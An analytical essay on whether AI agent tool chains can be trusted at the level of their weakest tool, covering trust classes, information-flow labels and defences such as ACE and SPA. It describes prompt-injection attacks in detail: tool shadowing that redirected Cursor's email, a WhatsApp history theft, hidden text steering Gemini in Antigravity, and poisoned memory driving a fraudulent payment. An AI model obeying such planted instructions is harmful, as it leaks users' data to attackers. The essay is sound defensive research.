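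Denning considered detecting every flow the main difficulty in enforcing security, and a language model makes this harder because nobody can observe which parts of the context led to a particular call. A missing arrow in ARM's graph is especially dangerous because it can raise a call's trust, since a call with no recorded data ancestors gets the highest level, SysInstr. The graph also omits tool descriptions, even though they have their own level and influence which tool the model chooses. If ARM recorded this influence, every call chosen with their help would fall below the default threshold.

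Under the influence-only premise, a call can count as safe and still leak data. If an employee entitled to see the salaries has the agent email them to people who aren't, the salaries leak even if everything that influenced the email has a high trust label.

### IronClaw's limit on tools

IronClaw, a personal AI assistant, limits which tools the model can use based on the lowest trust class among its active skills. The two classes are "Trusted", for skills the user has placed in a local folder or workspace, and "Installed", for skills from a registry or another outside source.

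| Active skills | Tools in the model's list |
|---|---|
| None | All |
| Trusted skills only | All |
| At least one installed skill | Eight read-only tools |

The eight tools search and read the assistant's memory, give the time, handle simple data, and list or search skills. A tool qualifies only if it provably writes no files, makes no network requests, runs no commands and changes nothing else. IronClaw's developers leave new tools off the list by default, and their security team has to review any addition. One of the automated tests activates a trusted skill and an installed skill together and checks that the tool for running shell commands is no longer available. Version 0.24.0 of IronClaw still bases the limit on the least trusted active skill.

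IronClaw removes the other tools from the list before the model receives it, so it doesn't rely on the model to refuse a malicious instruction. An installed skill with an instruction to email summaries to an outside address would have no effect, because the model has no email tool while the skill is active. IronClaw's definition of read-only is stricter than OpenAI's and would exclude a remote `summarize` because it uses the network.

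But the restriction makes many installed skills useless. For example, a skill for PDF forms that relies on a script can't run it without the shell. Users may respond by copying such skills into their local folder, where IronClaw treats them as trusted even though their contents haven't changed. The trust class then depends on how the skill arrived rather than on anything known about its author.

The limit also depends only on which skills are active at that moment. If none is active, a web page with hidden instructions can influence a model that has every tool available. When an installed skill becomes inactive, the full list of tools returns, even though text that the model wrote under the skill's influence may still be in the conversation. The low-water mark policy would keep the session at the lower level.

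Zeph, another agent program, has four classes for skills: trusted, verified, quarantined and blocked. Its code includes a function that returns the less trusted of two classes. According to bug-ops's documentation, Zeph quarantines newly discovered skills by default and denies access to the shell, file writing and web scraping while a quarantined skill is active. It also stores a hash of each skill's instructions and, by default, quarantines the skill if the hash changes, which helps keep labels correct after approval. But a "verified" skill, which has full access to tools, may have passed only a hash check.

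### When trust means a probability

People also use "trust" to mean how likely a tool is to behave correctly. The lowest probability in a chain is then only the best case for the whole chain, whereas the lowest label guarantees that every influence on an action has at least that level of trust.

Let pᵢ be the probability that tool *i* behaves correctly in a given task. All *n* tools can't behave correctly more often than the least reliable one does, so the minimum is an upper limit. For the lower limit, add up the probabilities of failure. The chance that at least one tool fails is at most this sum, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ). Subtracting it from 1 gives the least possible chance that they all behave, unless the result is negative, in which case the limit is zero:

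max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all behave) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

If three tools behave correctly with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, they fail on average once, five times and ten times in 100 runs. The reliability of a chain of all three depends on how often these failures occur in the same run.

| How the failures overlap | Runs with at least one failure, out of 100 | Chance that all three behave |
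|---|---|---|
| The two better tools fail only in runs where the worst one does, and their failures also overlap | 10 | 0.90 |
| The failures are independent | About 15.4 | About 0.846 |
| No two tools ever fail in the same run | 16 | 0.84 |

The gap grows with the length of the chain. If an agent uses twenty tools that each behave correctly 95% of the time, the minimum is still 0.95, but the chance that they all behave correctly is only about 0.36 if failures are independent. It could be zero if no two failures ever coincide. A value computed from twenty reviewed values can keep the "reviewed" label, but Denning's argument about combining values doesn't carry over to probabilities, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

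Tools that share code may fail together, which brings the chain's reliability closer to that of its least reliable tool. A platform would need evidence of this before relying on it. The individual probabilities are also hard to know because they depend on the inputs each tool gets in this chain, which may differ from the inputs in its tests. A hostile tool's past behaviour may be a poor guide because its developer can choose when to attack.

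### SkillFortify's scores and levels

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, uses a minimum to combine numerical trust scores. The paper describes SkillFortify, an open-source tool that analyses skills and the other skills they depend on. It gives each skill *s* a score T(s) between 0 and 1, and then an effective score that takes its dependencies into account:

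effective score = T(s) × the minimum of T(d) over all dependencies d

The dependencies include indirect ones. A skill without any keeps its own score.

Bhardwaj doesn't define the scores as probabilities, but explains the multiplication by comparing a chain's strength to the product of its links. However, the formula multiplies only once, so a perfect skill with two dependencies that each score 0.9 gets an effective score of 0.9. If the scores were probabilities, the result would be 0.81 if failures were independent, and at least 0.80 whether or not they were. With ten such dependencies, the effective score would still be 0.9, compared with about 0.35 under independence.

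Bhardwaj's formula uses a minimum because two dependencies may both rely on a third skill, and multiplying step by step could count that skill twice. Multiplying the scores of all the distinct dependencies would also avoid this, since each would count once. It would have the further advantage that the effective score falls as the number of imperfect dependencies grows. With Bhardwaj's formula, the effective score can never be lower than the square of the lowest individual score, however many dependencies there are.

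A skill's own score is a weighted average of four signals:

| Signal | Default weight | What a score of 0 means | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 0.3 | An anonymous author and no signature | An organisation's signature, a verified identity and a reproducible build |
| Behaviour | 0.3 | Analysis found critical violations | Analysis found nothing |
| Community | 0.2 | A new skill that nobody has used | A mature, widely used skill with no reported issues |
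| History | 0.2 | Past vulnerabilities or security incidents | A clean record |

Suppose a recently updated skill with no dependencies scores 0 for behaviour and 1 for everything else. Its total is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7. SkillFortify turns scores into four levels, and 0.7 falls in L2, "community verified", which runs from 0.50 to just below 0.75. Bhardwaj describes L2 skills as having passed basic behavioural analysis, but this one scored 0 for behaviour. It would still meet Bhardwaj's example of a company policy that requires at least L2 for production.

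A skill with full marks on the other signals can reach L3, "formally verified", with a behaviour score of only 0.17, which brings its total to 0.751, just over the threshold. An anonymous, unsigned skill with full marks on the other three signals is in L2, even though L0 is the level named "unsigned".

The levels also depend on time. By default, a skill's score halves about every 69 days without an update. A skill that starts with a perfect score and needs no changes drops out of L3 after about 29 days and reaches L0 after about 139, although its signature is still valid. Lowering trust in neglected software is sensible, but a user who sees only the level can't tell an old skill with a valid signature from an unsigned new one.

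Averaging lets a high score on one signal offset a serious failure on another. Taking the minimum of the four signals would reject the skill with the failed analysis, but it would also score every new skill 0, because nobody has used it yet. A better policy would set a separate minimum for behaviour and count popularity only for skills that meet it.

### Scores between the average and the minimum

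Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose a compromise between averaging and taking the minimum. They score five aspects of a single agent, including whether its statements are reliable and whether it keeps to its role. If one aspect depends on another that scores badly, its score falls too. They then combine the five adjusted scores Tᵢ, with weights αᵢ that add up to 1:

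composite = (α₁T₁ᵖ + … + α₅T₅ᵖ)^(1/p), where p is negative

The more negative *p* is, the closer the composite comes to the minimum. With equal weights and *p* = −6, the value in their simulation, four adjusted scores of 1 and one of 0.3 give a composite of about 0.39, compared with an ordinary average of 0.86. An agent gets a capability only if the composite is high enough and the aspects that the capability depends on also meet their own thresholds. SkillFortify's levels lack this second test.

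Nipu and colleagues use the formula to combine different kinds of evidence about one agent, and it suits that purpose. It would be a bad estimate of a chain's reliability. For the three tools above, equal weights and *p* = −6 give about 0.94, but the chance that all three behave can't be higher than 0.90. A composite of this type is never lower than the lowest score it combines, so it tends to overstate how reliable a chain is.

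Oliver and Kuure define a system's trust as the lowest among its components, but then question whether this matches how real systems work. In their example, the main board of a medical ventilator has a security chip that can sign evidence of the software the board runs, while the ventilator's sensors can supply only serial numbers, with no cryptographic proof. The minimum rule would give the whole ventilator the lowest level because of one sensor. But the main board may be able to protect the system from a faulty or false sensor, and if so, the whole device could deserve full trust.

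Outsiders may also be unable to examine the sensors, because a system often presents evidence only at its outer boundary. A remote tool server can rely on other services that the agent's platform never sees, so the platform can't include their trust levels when it takes the minimum. Oliver and Kuure conclude that a component's effect on trust depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Their model doesn't yet handle such cases well, and they leave a better rule for future work.

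## Which tools and data count as parts of a chain

The proof that the lowest-label rule is sound assumes that the platform records everything that influences an action. A log of calls can be incomplete, because a tool the agent never calls, a company behind a tool, or a file from last week can influence an action without having an entry in the log. In the salary task, the log has four entries, from `read_file` to `send_email`, and a platform that took the lowest label among those four tools and their results could miss these other influences.

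### Tools that the agent never calls

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers connected the coding agent Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a hostile server with a tool for adding two numbers. The adding tool's description included a false statement that the email tool had to send every message to a particular address. When the user asked Cursor to email a different recipient, Cursor sent the message to the address in the description instead.

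Security researchers call this tool shadowing. The tool that adds the instructions doesn't have to run, so the log can show only one call, to a trusted email tool. The lowest-class rule would then give the chain the email tool's class.

*Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes another Invariant Labs demonstration, in which a tool offers a fact of the day. The tool's server later replaced its description with one that changed how a trusted WhatsApp tool sent messages, so the user's message history went to the attacker. Cursor asked for approval, but the stolen text was outside the visible part of the window. Pinning would catch this change, but not the adding tool, which was malicious from the start.

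Older models often followed such descriptions. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports a success rate above 70% for shadowing. In *MCP-ITP* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested models mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that hand-written descriptions of tools that were never called misdirected them in about 4% to 66% of cases. According to *MCPTox* (2025), models rarely refused, because the harmful action was an ordinary use of a trusted tool. Shaikh and Montaruli found that the strongest recent models resist poisoned descriptions much better, but a sound rule can't depend on their always doing so.

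The minimum is sound only if it includes every tool description that was in the context when the model chose the call. The basic method in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) meets this condition by combining the labels of all the messages and tool definitions the model received. The paper calls the method sound but possibly too conservative. If the agent in the salary task writes the summary itself and never calls `summarize`, the tool's unreviewed description is still in the context, so the email gets the lowest label, as does every other call the model makes while the description is there.

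A platform can reduce this drawback by loading definitions only on demand, or by giving a reviewed and pinned description a higher label than a new one. Neither measure helps once the agent has loaded an unreviewed tool.

Another option is to count only the tool descriptions that influenced a call. *MindGuard* (2025) estimates how strongly each registered tool did so, and a platform could ignore any tool below a threshold. The rule would then be only as sound as the estimate, since an attacker could look for a description that works while staying under the threshold. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions a stricter method, by Siddiqui and colleagues, that identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone. The discarded messages can't directly influence the new response, although they may have affected which messages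 the method kept.

Such methods also need a way to divide the context into parts that can be labeled separately. A web agent could, for example, label text by its source website. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists choosing these parts as an open challenge, because a model processes text from many sources as one stream.

### Services and libraries behind a tool

Suppose the publisher of `fetch_url` sends each request through another company's service. The log lists only `fetch_url`, but the other company can see which pages the agent requests and alter what comes back. Libraries create a similar problem. Invariant Labs compares hostile MCP servers with packages on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, where an attacker can upload a package and add harmful code later.

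Approval of a tool extends to the parties behind it only if trust is transitive. According to *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University lecture slide, if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. A network of such relationships is therefore only as secure as its least secure member, which amounts to the lowest-class rule applied to suppliers.

In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) argue against treating trust as transitive. If A trusts B and trust passed along automatically, B could add to the things A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. In *Living in an Impossible World*, Christianson (2013) gives the example of a hierarchy of authorities that vouch for people's cryptographic keys. A user who needs a stranger's key from another branch has to trust every authority in the hierarchy.

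Christianson separates trust from reliance. If Alice relies on Bob to do something and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. Christianson uses "trust" to mean acting as if someone will respect one's interests while accepting the risk that they won't. Alice can rely on Carol without trusting her if Alice can check the work. For example, Bob may issue a security certificate based on tests that Carol ran, but Alice can repeat the tests if they are public and she has the skill.

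This distinction explains much of the disagreement. The slide is right that harm can reach Alice through anyone in the chain of reliance. But a platform that approves `fetch_url` has made no judgement about the company behind it. A sound minimum must therefore include everything the tool relies on, with the lowest label for any supplier the platform hasn't assessed. Since most tools use some software the platform has never reviewed, most would fall into the lowest class, and the classes would no longer help anyone choose between tools.

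Jøsang (2007) takes a middle position in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calling trust "only conditionally transitive". Alice may leave her child with Bob, and Bob may take his car to Eric, but this gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with her child or her car. For Alice to gain trust in Eric through Bob, she and Bob must need Eric for the same purpose, such as car repair, and Bob must recommend him to her. Alice also needs grounds for trusting Bob's recommendations about mechanics, which is different from trusting Bob to repair cars. Bob should normally base his recommendation on his own experience, because otherwise people may repeat each other's opinions in a circle. Jøsang and Pope set out requirements of this kind for whole networks in *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity*.

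A platform could accept a publisher's assurance about a supplier on similar terms. The publisher would have to name the supplier and test it for the job it does in this tool. The platform would also need evidence that the publisher chooses suppliers well, which a review of the publisher's own code doesn't provide.

Even an honest, first-hand recommendation for the right purpose can mislead. In another of Christianson's examples, Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol gave him excellent service. But Carol did so because she fancies him, and Alice gets a worse deal. A supplier could likewise behave well for a large publisher that tests it and badly for an unknown user.

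A platform can instead limit what a supplier can do. Christianson cites Helen Nissenbaum's example of a psychopath in shackles. Alice may feel secure in the same room because of the shackles, not because she trusts him. A library inside a tool's sandbox can likewise do only what the sandbox allows, but the sandbox doesn't limit what a remote company does with data it has already received.

### What earlier sessions leave behind

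In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an attack that takes two days. On Monday, a user asks an agent to retrieve an invoice and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed on Monday. Tuesday's log could show only a memory lookup and a payment, both made with platform-built tools.

The minimum must therefore include whatever influenced the stored details in any earlier session. The platform can do this only if it stores a label with each item and restores the label when the agent reads the item again. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives a stored summary the combined labels of all the records it draws on.

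A model can also write something that shows no trace of the hostile text it has read. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) treats whether content influenced a later decision as undecidable in general. Its defence marks everything the model writes after exposure as untrusted, unless a separate procedure clears it.

These labels accumulate, which researchers call label creep. In *APPA* (2026), as under the low-water mark policy, a session's label never rises. If the agent saves what it writes and reads it again the next day, the low label carries over. An agent that reads the web every day could soon have little in its memory above the lowest label.

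*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures label creep in simulated groups of agents with persistent memory. In most of the experiments, a task had 20 tool calls. Some calls introduced a "high-sensitivity" label, and any agent that received labelled data kept the label permanently. The researchers used the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it as a proxy for how much useful work a strict policy might block. The label concerned secrecy, but a low-trust label would spread in the same way.

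With five agents and four sensitive calls, this share was about five percentage points higher when all messages went through a central agent than when the agents that had to communicate were linked directly. Using more agents lowered the share, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Keeping the sensitive tools on a few agents also helped. No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need procedures for removing labels safely. The simulation used no language models, and a real platform wouldn't necessarily refuse a call under a sensitive label.

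A subagent can also keep a low label away from the main agent. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the subagent reads untrusted data and returns a message in a labelled container. The main agent can forward the message without opening it, so the main agent's label doesn't change. This works for the salary task if the main agent only has to forward the summary. If the main agent has to read the summary to decide who should receive it, the agent takes on the summary's label.

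### The cost of counting everything

An agent can also learn something from a refused call, so the minimum has to include refusals as influences on later calls. Chinaei acknowledges that this may block harmless calls.

Using the lowest trust label among all these influences may be sound, but it leaves the agent unable to do much. Once the user loads `summarize`, every later email in that session gets the lowest label, even if the agent hasn't called the tool. Leaving these influences out is also a problem. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that instructions from one compromised server can affect later calls to uncompromised servers.

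### Planning before tools can interfere

In *ACE* (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), Li, Mallick and colleagues propose to keep most of these influences away from the model that decides which tools to call. Their design fixes the plan before any tool can influence it. They presented the work at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

The planning model receives only the user's request and, if necessary, a description of the working environment from a trusted source. It isn't told which tools the user has installed, so it invents the ones it needs, giving each a name, a description and a type for every input and output. It then writes a short program that calls them. For a request to summarise a document, the program calls a `DocumentLoader` and passes the text to a `TextSummarizer`. The program uses a restricted form of Python that allows loops and conditions but can't open files or run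 new code.

ACE then matches each invented tool to an installed one. It first removes installed tools whose descriptions are too different, then has a model judge each remaining pair separately. A malicious description can therefore exaggerate how well its own tool fits, but it can't make the model reject a competing tool.

Before running a plan, ACE checks where data would go. Each tool has a clearance, and ACE tracks the data's labels through every step, including loops and conditions. In one example, ACE rejects a plan that would pass bank details to an email tool cleared only for personal data. In the salary task, ACE would reject a plan that gives the spreadsheet to `summarize`, unless someone had cleared that tool for salary data.

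An ordinary program then carries out the plan. Each tool runs in its own container, an isolated environment with limited permissions, and gets only the data it needs. The tools can't communicate with each other directly. ACE treats each tool's result as data of the expected type, such as a number, and no model reads it to choose the next step.

Under this design, the hostile adding tool could influence an email only if ACE matched it to a step in the plan. The chain therefore consists of the request, the matched tools, and the data passed between them, rather than everything in the context.

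### What ACE stops and what it costs

Li and colleagues tested ACE against three attacks that had worked on IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs tools separately but lets a model read their descriptions and results. In each attack, the user wants to compare fares from an honest app, MetroHail, and a hostile one, QuickRide.

| QuickRide's attack | Result with IsolateGPT | Result with ACE |
|---|---|---|
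| Its result claims that criminals are using all fare apps | An error message and no fares | MetroHail's fare, and an error for QuickRide |
| Its result tells the model to report a false fare for MetroHail | The false fare | MetroHail's real fare, and an error for QuickRide |
| Its description tells the planner to leave out MetroHail | Only QuickRide's fare | Both fares |

The attacks through results failed because QuickRide returned text where the plan expected a price.

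The researchers also used InjecAgent, a benchmark with instructions planted in tool results. ACE called none of the attackers' tools in 1,054 cases, while 7% of the attacks succeeded against a small model trained to separate instructions from data. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, ACE called an attacker's tool in 3 of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues don't count these as violations, because the tool's description suited the task and the planted instructions played no part. But a hostile tool that suits the task is still dangerous because it receives whatever data its step requires.

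ACE's success at ordinary work depended on the model. On InjecAgent, it ran the right tool without an error in about 84% of cases with GPT-4o, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. That benchmark doesn't check whether the final answer is correct. A set of tasks from LangChain does:

| Models | Typing a word with one tool | Typing a word with 26 tools | Answering questions from a database |
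|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o with o3-mini | 100% | 80.0% | 66.7% |

These scores are for ACE only, so they don't show how many failures the defence caused. The models are also old, and current ones would probably write better plans. Matching will still cost more as users install more tools, because ACE may have to check every possible pair. With GPT-4.1, an average request cost $0.01 with one tool and $0.27 with 26.

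ACE doesn't control several kinds of influence. A tool with network access can rely on outside services that ACE doesn't examine. An earlier version of the paper, *ACE* (2025), states that the user must label every information source, and that the check won't detect leaks from a source without the right label. It also excludes attacks in which a tool escapes from its container or learns about the host computer indirectly. Li and colleagues give no formal guarantee of privacy, because the full behaviour of Python is too complex for their analysis.

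Fixing the plan in advance also rules out some tasks. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a manager's latest email requests, the steps depend on the email's contents, so the planner can't write them beforehand. A fixed plan can also still use false data. ACE rejects a sentence where a price is required, but a false price passes this check because it has the right type.

ACE also handles only one request at a time, so it doesn't address the invoice attack. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, extends the approach to stored data. Its planner receives a short description of each stored item but not the contents. SPA restores the contents, with their original label, only when the plan runs. It rejects any plan in which data with a low label would drive an action that requires a higher one.

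Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, and on their own version of it, in which tasks continue over several requests. With the label checks on, attacks succeeded 0% of the time on the original and 0.2% on the longer version. But the share of tasks SPA completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the longer version.

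SPA's memory worked fairly well. With the checks on, it retrieved 89.9% of the available stored items that later requests needed, compared with 95.4% with them off. In an optional mode that hides the installed tools from the planner, as ACE does, the main difficulty was matching the tools the planner invented to real ones. In most of the tasks lost in the ordinary mode, the user wanted the agent to act on outside data. An honest supplier's invoice also comes from outside, so a strict check that blocks Tuesday's fraudulent payment would also block a legitimate one.

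## Chains that are less safe than their least trusted tool

The lowest-class rule treats a chain as safe when every tool in it is highly trusted, so a single harmful chain of highly trusted tools refutes it. Researchers have described several such chains. Some require an attacker, while others can cause harm even when neither the tools nor the user is malicious. The lowest-label rule would have stopped some of these chains but not all.

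### Platform-built tools and a stranger's text

Suppose the company builds every tool in the salary task, so the chain is in the highest trust class. A model that follows the hidden instruction on the web page will still use the company's own `send_email` to send the salary table to a stranger.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names the three capabilities that make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker needs the first to have something to steal, the second to give the agent instructions, and the third to get the data out. None of the three depends on who built the tools. A single official mail tool can supply all of them, since it reads private messages, returns text from strangers, and sends mail.

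Willison also reports a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. The researchers hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like an integration guide. Following these instructions, Google's Gemini model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then sent them out by having a browser subagent visit a malicious site. Antigravity's own tools could carry out every step, so the attack required no hostile tool.

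The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describe a similar demonstration with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. They consider the code tool the critical part, since a single injected instruction can make an agent with an unrestricted shell leak data, whether the shell came through MCP or with the host. Reviewing the calendar server more carefully wouldn't have helped.

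The lowest-label rule would have caught both attacks, provided the platform recorded the right influences. The integration guide has a low label because a stranger wrote it, so the visit to the malicious site gets a low label too. But a monitor that tracks only the data copied into a call's arguments could miss a subtler attack. If the guide contained an instruction to post a settings file to the team's usual public page, the decision to post would come from the attacker, but the file and the address would not.

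### A leak with no attacker

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, Microsoft, 2026) gives an example that involves no hostile text. One tool reads files and another sends web requests. Each passes its own security check, but an agent that has both can read an internal document and post it to an outside server.

The same thing happens in the salary task if the user has the agent email the spreadsheet to a distribution list that includes people who aren't allowed to see salaries. Both `read_file` and `send_email` are platform-built and work as described.

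The lowest-label rule allows this email too, because nothing with a low label influenced it. To catch the leak, the platform would need secrecy labels and access to the list's membership.

In another of Schneider and colleagues' examples, a database tool handles Confidential data, and a planning tool is approved only for Internal data, which is less sensitive. If the agent passes a query result to the planning tool, that tool processes Confidential data without the required access controls, even though no data leaves the organisation.

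A platform that used one scale for both trust and secrecy would make this worse by giving each chain the lowest rating among its tools. The chain would get the planning tool's Internal rating even though it contains Confidential data.

### Two safe capabilities that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking components separately can't guarantee the safety of a system built from them. In the proof's model, a capability is anything the system has or can achieve, such as a user's travel profile or a flight search. Rules state which capabilities produce others, and a rule may need several at once. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, an agent can find the best combination of prices only after it has the user's profile, a list of flights and a list of hotels.

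The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach from it. Computing it means starting with the set, adding the output of every rule whose requirements the set already meets, and repeating until nothing new appears. Spera calls a set safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, which produces f from u₁ and u₂ together. Only f is forbidden.

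| Starting set | Does the rule apply? | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {u₁} | No, u₂ is missing | {u₁} | Yes |
| {u₂} | No, u₁ is missing | {u₂} | Yes |
| {u₁, u₂} | Yes | {u₁, u₂, f} | No |

This table is the whole proof of Spera's Theorem 9.2, that combining two safe sets can give an unsafe one.

Suppose the company lets its agent send an outside consultant a list of salaries by staff number. It also lets the agent send the consultant the staff directory, which matches staff numbers to names. Neither file alone shows what any named person earns, but a consultant with both can work it out. Here u₁ is having the salary list, u₂ is having the directory, and f is knowing a named person's salary.

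The failure requires a rule that needs two capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, each capability in a closure would trace back through single steps to one starting capability, and the original set containing it would already have been unsafe on its own. A platform that records only how individual capabilities lead to others therefore can't represent the problem without adding artificial steps.

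The platform can't solve this by choosing better classes either. Suppose it allows any chain whose class is at least *h*. To allow u₁ and u₂ each on its own, it has to give both a class of at least *h*. A chain of the two takes the lower class, which is still at least *h*, so the platform allows the combination too. However many classes there are, it can block the combination only by putting u₁ or u₂ below *h*, which would also block that one when it is harmless.

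The lowest-label rule fails for the same reason, since the salary list and the directory can both have high trust labels. Ordinary secrecy labels don't help either, because under Denning's rule for combined data, a consultant who may receive each file may also receive the combination. The platform would have to keep a record of what it has sent and refuse to send whichever file comes second.

### Minimal unsafe sets

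Spera calls a set of capabilities minimal unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one capability makes it safe. The three-capability example has two such sets, {u₁, u₂} and {f}.

The minimal unsafe sets determine which sets of capabilities are safe. By Theorem 9.3, removing capabilities from a safe set can't make it unsafe, because a system that starts with less can't reach more. Every unsafe set contains a minimal one, which can be found by removing capabilities one at a time as long as the remaining set is unsafe. By Theorem 11.2, a group of agents that are each safe alone is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. The same reasoning applies to a single agent's tools.

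Willison's trifecta fits this description. If the forbidden outcome is theft by an outsider through injected text, the three capabilities form a minimal unsafe set. Every pair of them is safe, so checking tools in pairs would miss the danger. Schneider and colleagues found another kind of problem that pairwise checks can miss. If three tools may run only in network zones A and B, B and C, and A and C respectively, every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

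The minimal unsafe sets depend on how harm is defined. If the forbidden outcome is any leak of private data, even an accidental one, then access to private data and a way to communicate externally are enough to make a set unsafe. Someone also has to write down all the rules, because a missing rule can make an unsafe set look safe.

The model is also sometimes too strict, because closure covers everything a system could do. An agent with a file reader and a mail sender counts as unsafe for the whole session, even if the user only wants to read a file.

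Two of Spera's other claims are wrong, although the theorems above don't depend on them. Theorem 8.4 states that gains in capability are submodular, which means that an addition never brings more to a larger set than to a smaller one. This fails in the paper's own example, where u₁ and u₂ each add one capability when starting from nothing, but together add three because f also appears. Spera's guarantee for adding capabilities greedily, one at a time, relies on this theorem and is therefore unsupported.

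There is a fast way to decide whether a set B is minimal unsafe. It computes the closure of B to confirm that B is unsafe, then removes each member in turn and confirms that the rest is safe. This takes |B| + 1 closures, and Spera's algorithm computes each one in time proportional to the size of the rule set. Yet Spera's Theorem 9.4 states that this decision problem is coNP-complete, which would rule out a fast general method unless P = NP. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take very long, because there may be a huge number of them.

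### Two adequately rated computers

The US government faced a related problem when it began to connect its secure computers. It rated each computer by how reliably it kept data of different secrecy apart, using the classes C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1, from lowest to highest. *Computer Security Requirements* (DoD Computer Security Center, 1985) set the minimum class for each level of risk, based on how secret the data was and how little clearance the users had.

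The Trusted Network Interpretation (1987), one of the government manuals known as *The Rainbow Books*, applies these ratings to networks. It describes what it calls the cascading problem with this example:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | TOP SECRET and SECRET | SECRET and CONFIDENTIAL |
| Lowest clearance among its users | SECRET | CONFIDENTIAL |

Each computer handles two neighbouring levels, and each has a rating that is adequate for that range. Someone then connects them so that SECRET data can pass from A to B. An attacker can now do the following:

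1. Defeat the protection in System A and relabel TOP SECRET data as SECRET.
2. Have the network send that data to System B.
3. Defeat the protection in System B and relabel the same data as CONFIDENTIAL.

Before the two computers were connected, a break-in at either one could expose data to people cleared one level too low. Now people cleared only for CONFIDENTIAL can read TOP SECRET data. The network covers three levels, and the government's guidelines call for a B3 computer to protect that range.

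If both computers are rated B2, the lowest-class rule rates the network B2 as well. This correctly describes the weakest barrier, but a rating that was enough for each computer alone is not enough for the two together. To fix this, the manual suggests replacing either computer with a B3 system.

Checking each transfer separately doesn't reveal the problem. The manual's interconnection rule allows a system to send data only to a system approved for the data's level or a higher one. The transfer in step 2 obeys this rule, because the data is labeled SECRET and System B may handle SECRET data. The later *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* acknowledges that the rule alone can't guarantee that classified data is as safe in a network as on a separate computer.

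Denning's result about sequences of secure operations and the lowest-label rule both depend on correct labels. Step 1 has made a label incorrect, so neither helps here.

The manual's rule therefore covers whole paths. In the example, A lowers the data from TOP SECRET to SECRET and passes it to B, which lowers it to CONFIDENTIAL. The manual requires at least one computer that lowers the level along such a path to have a class high enough for the entire drop, so two B2 computers are not enough.

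An attacker who has to defeat two computers can pose a greater threat than one who has to defeat only one, though this may seem odd. The manual accepts that the risk is sometimes insignificant, because the attacker has to coordinate both break-ins. If the computers share no software or users, the people responsible for the network may decide to ignore the cascade.

Agent tools often lack this separation. Suppose a company has a reviewed tool that removes names from restricted files for internal use, and another that prepares internal files for publication. The reviewers of each tool considered what would happen if it let data through to the next level, but when an agent chains the tools, two mistakes can make restricted data public. If both tools use the same model to decide what to remove, a document that misleads one may well mislead the other.

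The same manual does use a lowest-class rule in a narrower case. When an access-control component rated C2 or higher is combined with one that keeps audit records, the combination gets the lower of the two classes. The two components do different jobs, and the manual requires the combination to preserve the access-control component's policy.

### Secure systems that leak when connected

In the cascade, an attacker breaks both systems, but in the late 1980s the computer scientist Daryl McCullough proved that security can fail even when both work perfectly. He studied a form of secrecy now called generalized noninterference, which requires that someone who sees only a system's public output can't learn anything about its secret input.

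In a simplified version of McCullough's example, two machines exchange secret messages. Each machine publicly announces whether it has handled an odd or even number of them by a certain moment. Each also sends a random number of extra secret messages, so an observer who sees only one machine's announcement learns nothing about the messages that machine received.

Now suppose the machines are connected so that they send all their extra messages to each other. Both count the same shared messages, but the first also receives secret messages from outside. If one machine announces "odd" and the other "even", an observer can tell that the number of outside messages was odd, so there was at least one. The random messages hid this information only as long as the observer couldn't compare the two counts.

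Both machines could have the same certificate of secrecy, and the lowest-class rule would extend it to the pair even though the pair leaks. Strict secrecy labels would prevent the leak, since secret messages influence both machines' announcements. But they would also block each machine's announcements when it is used alone, which are safe. If the platform instead relies on the certificates and labels the announcements public, those labels become wrong once the machines are connected.

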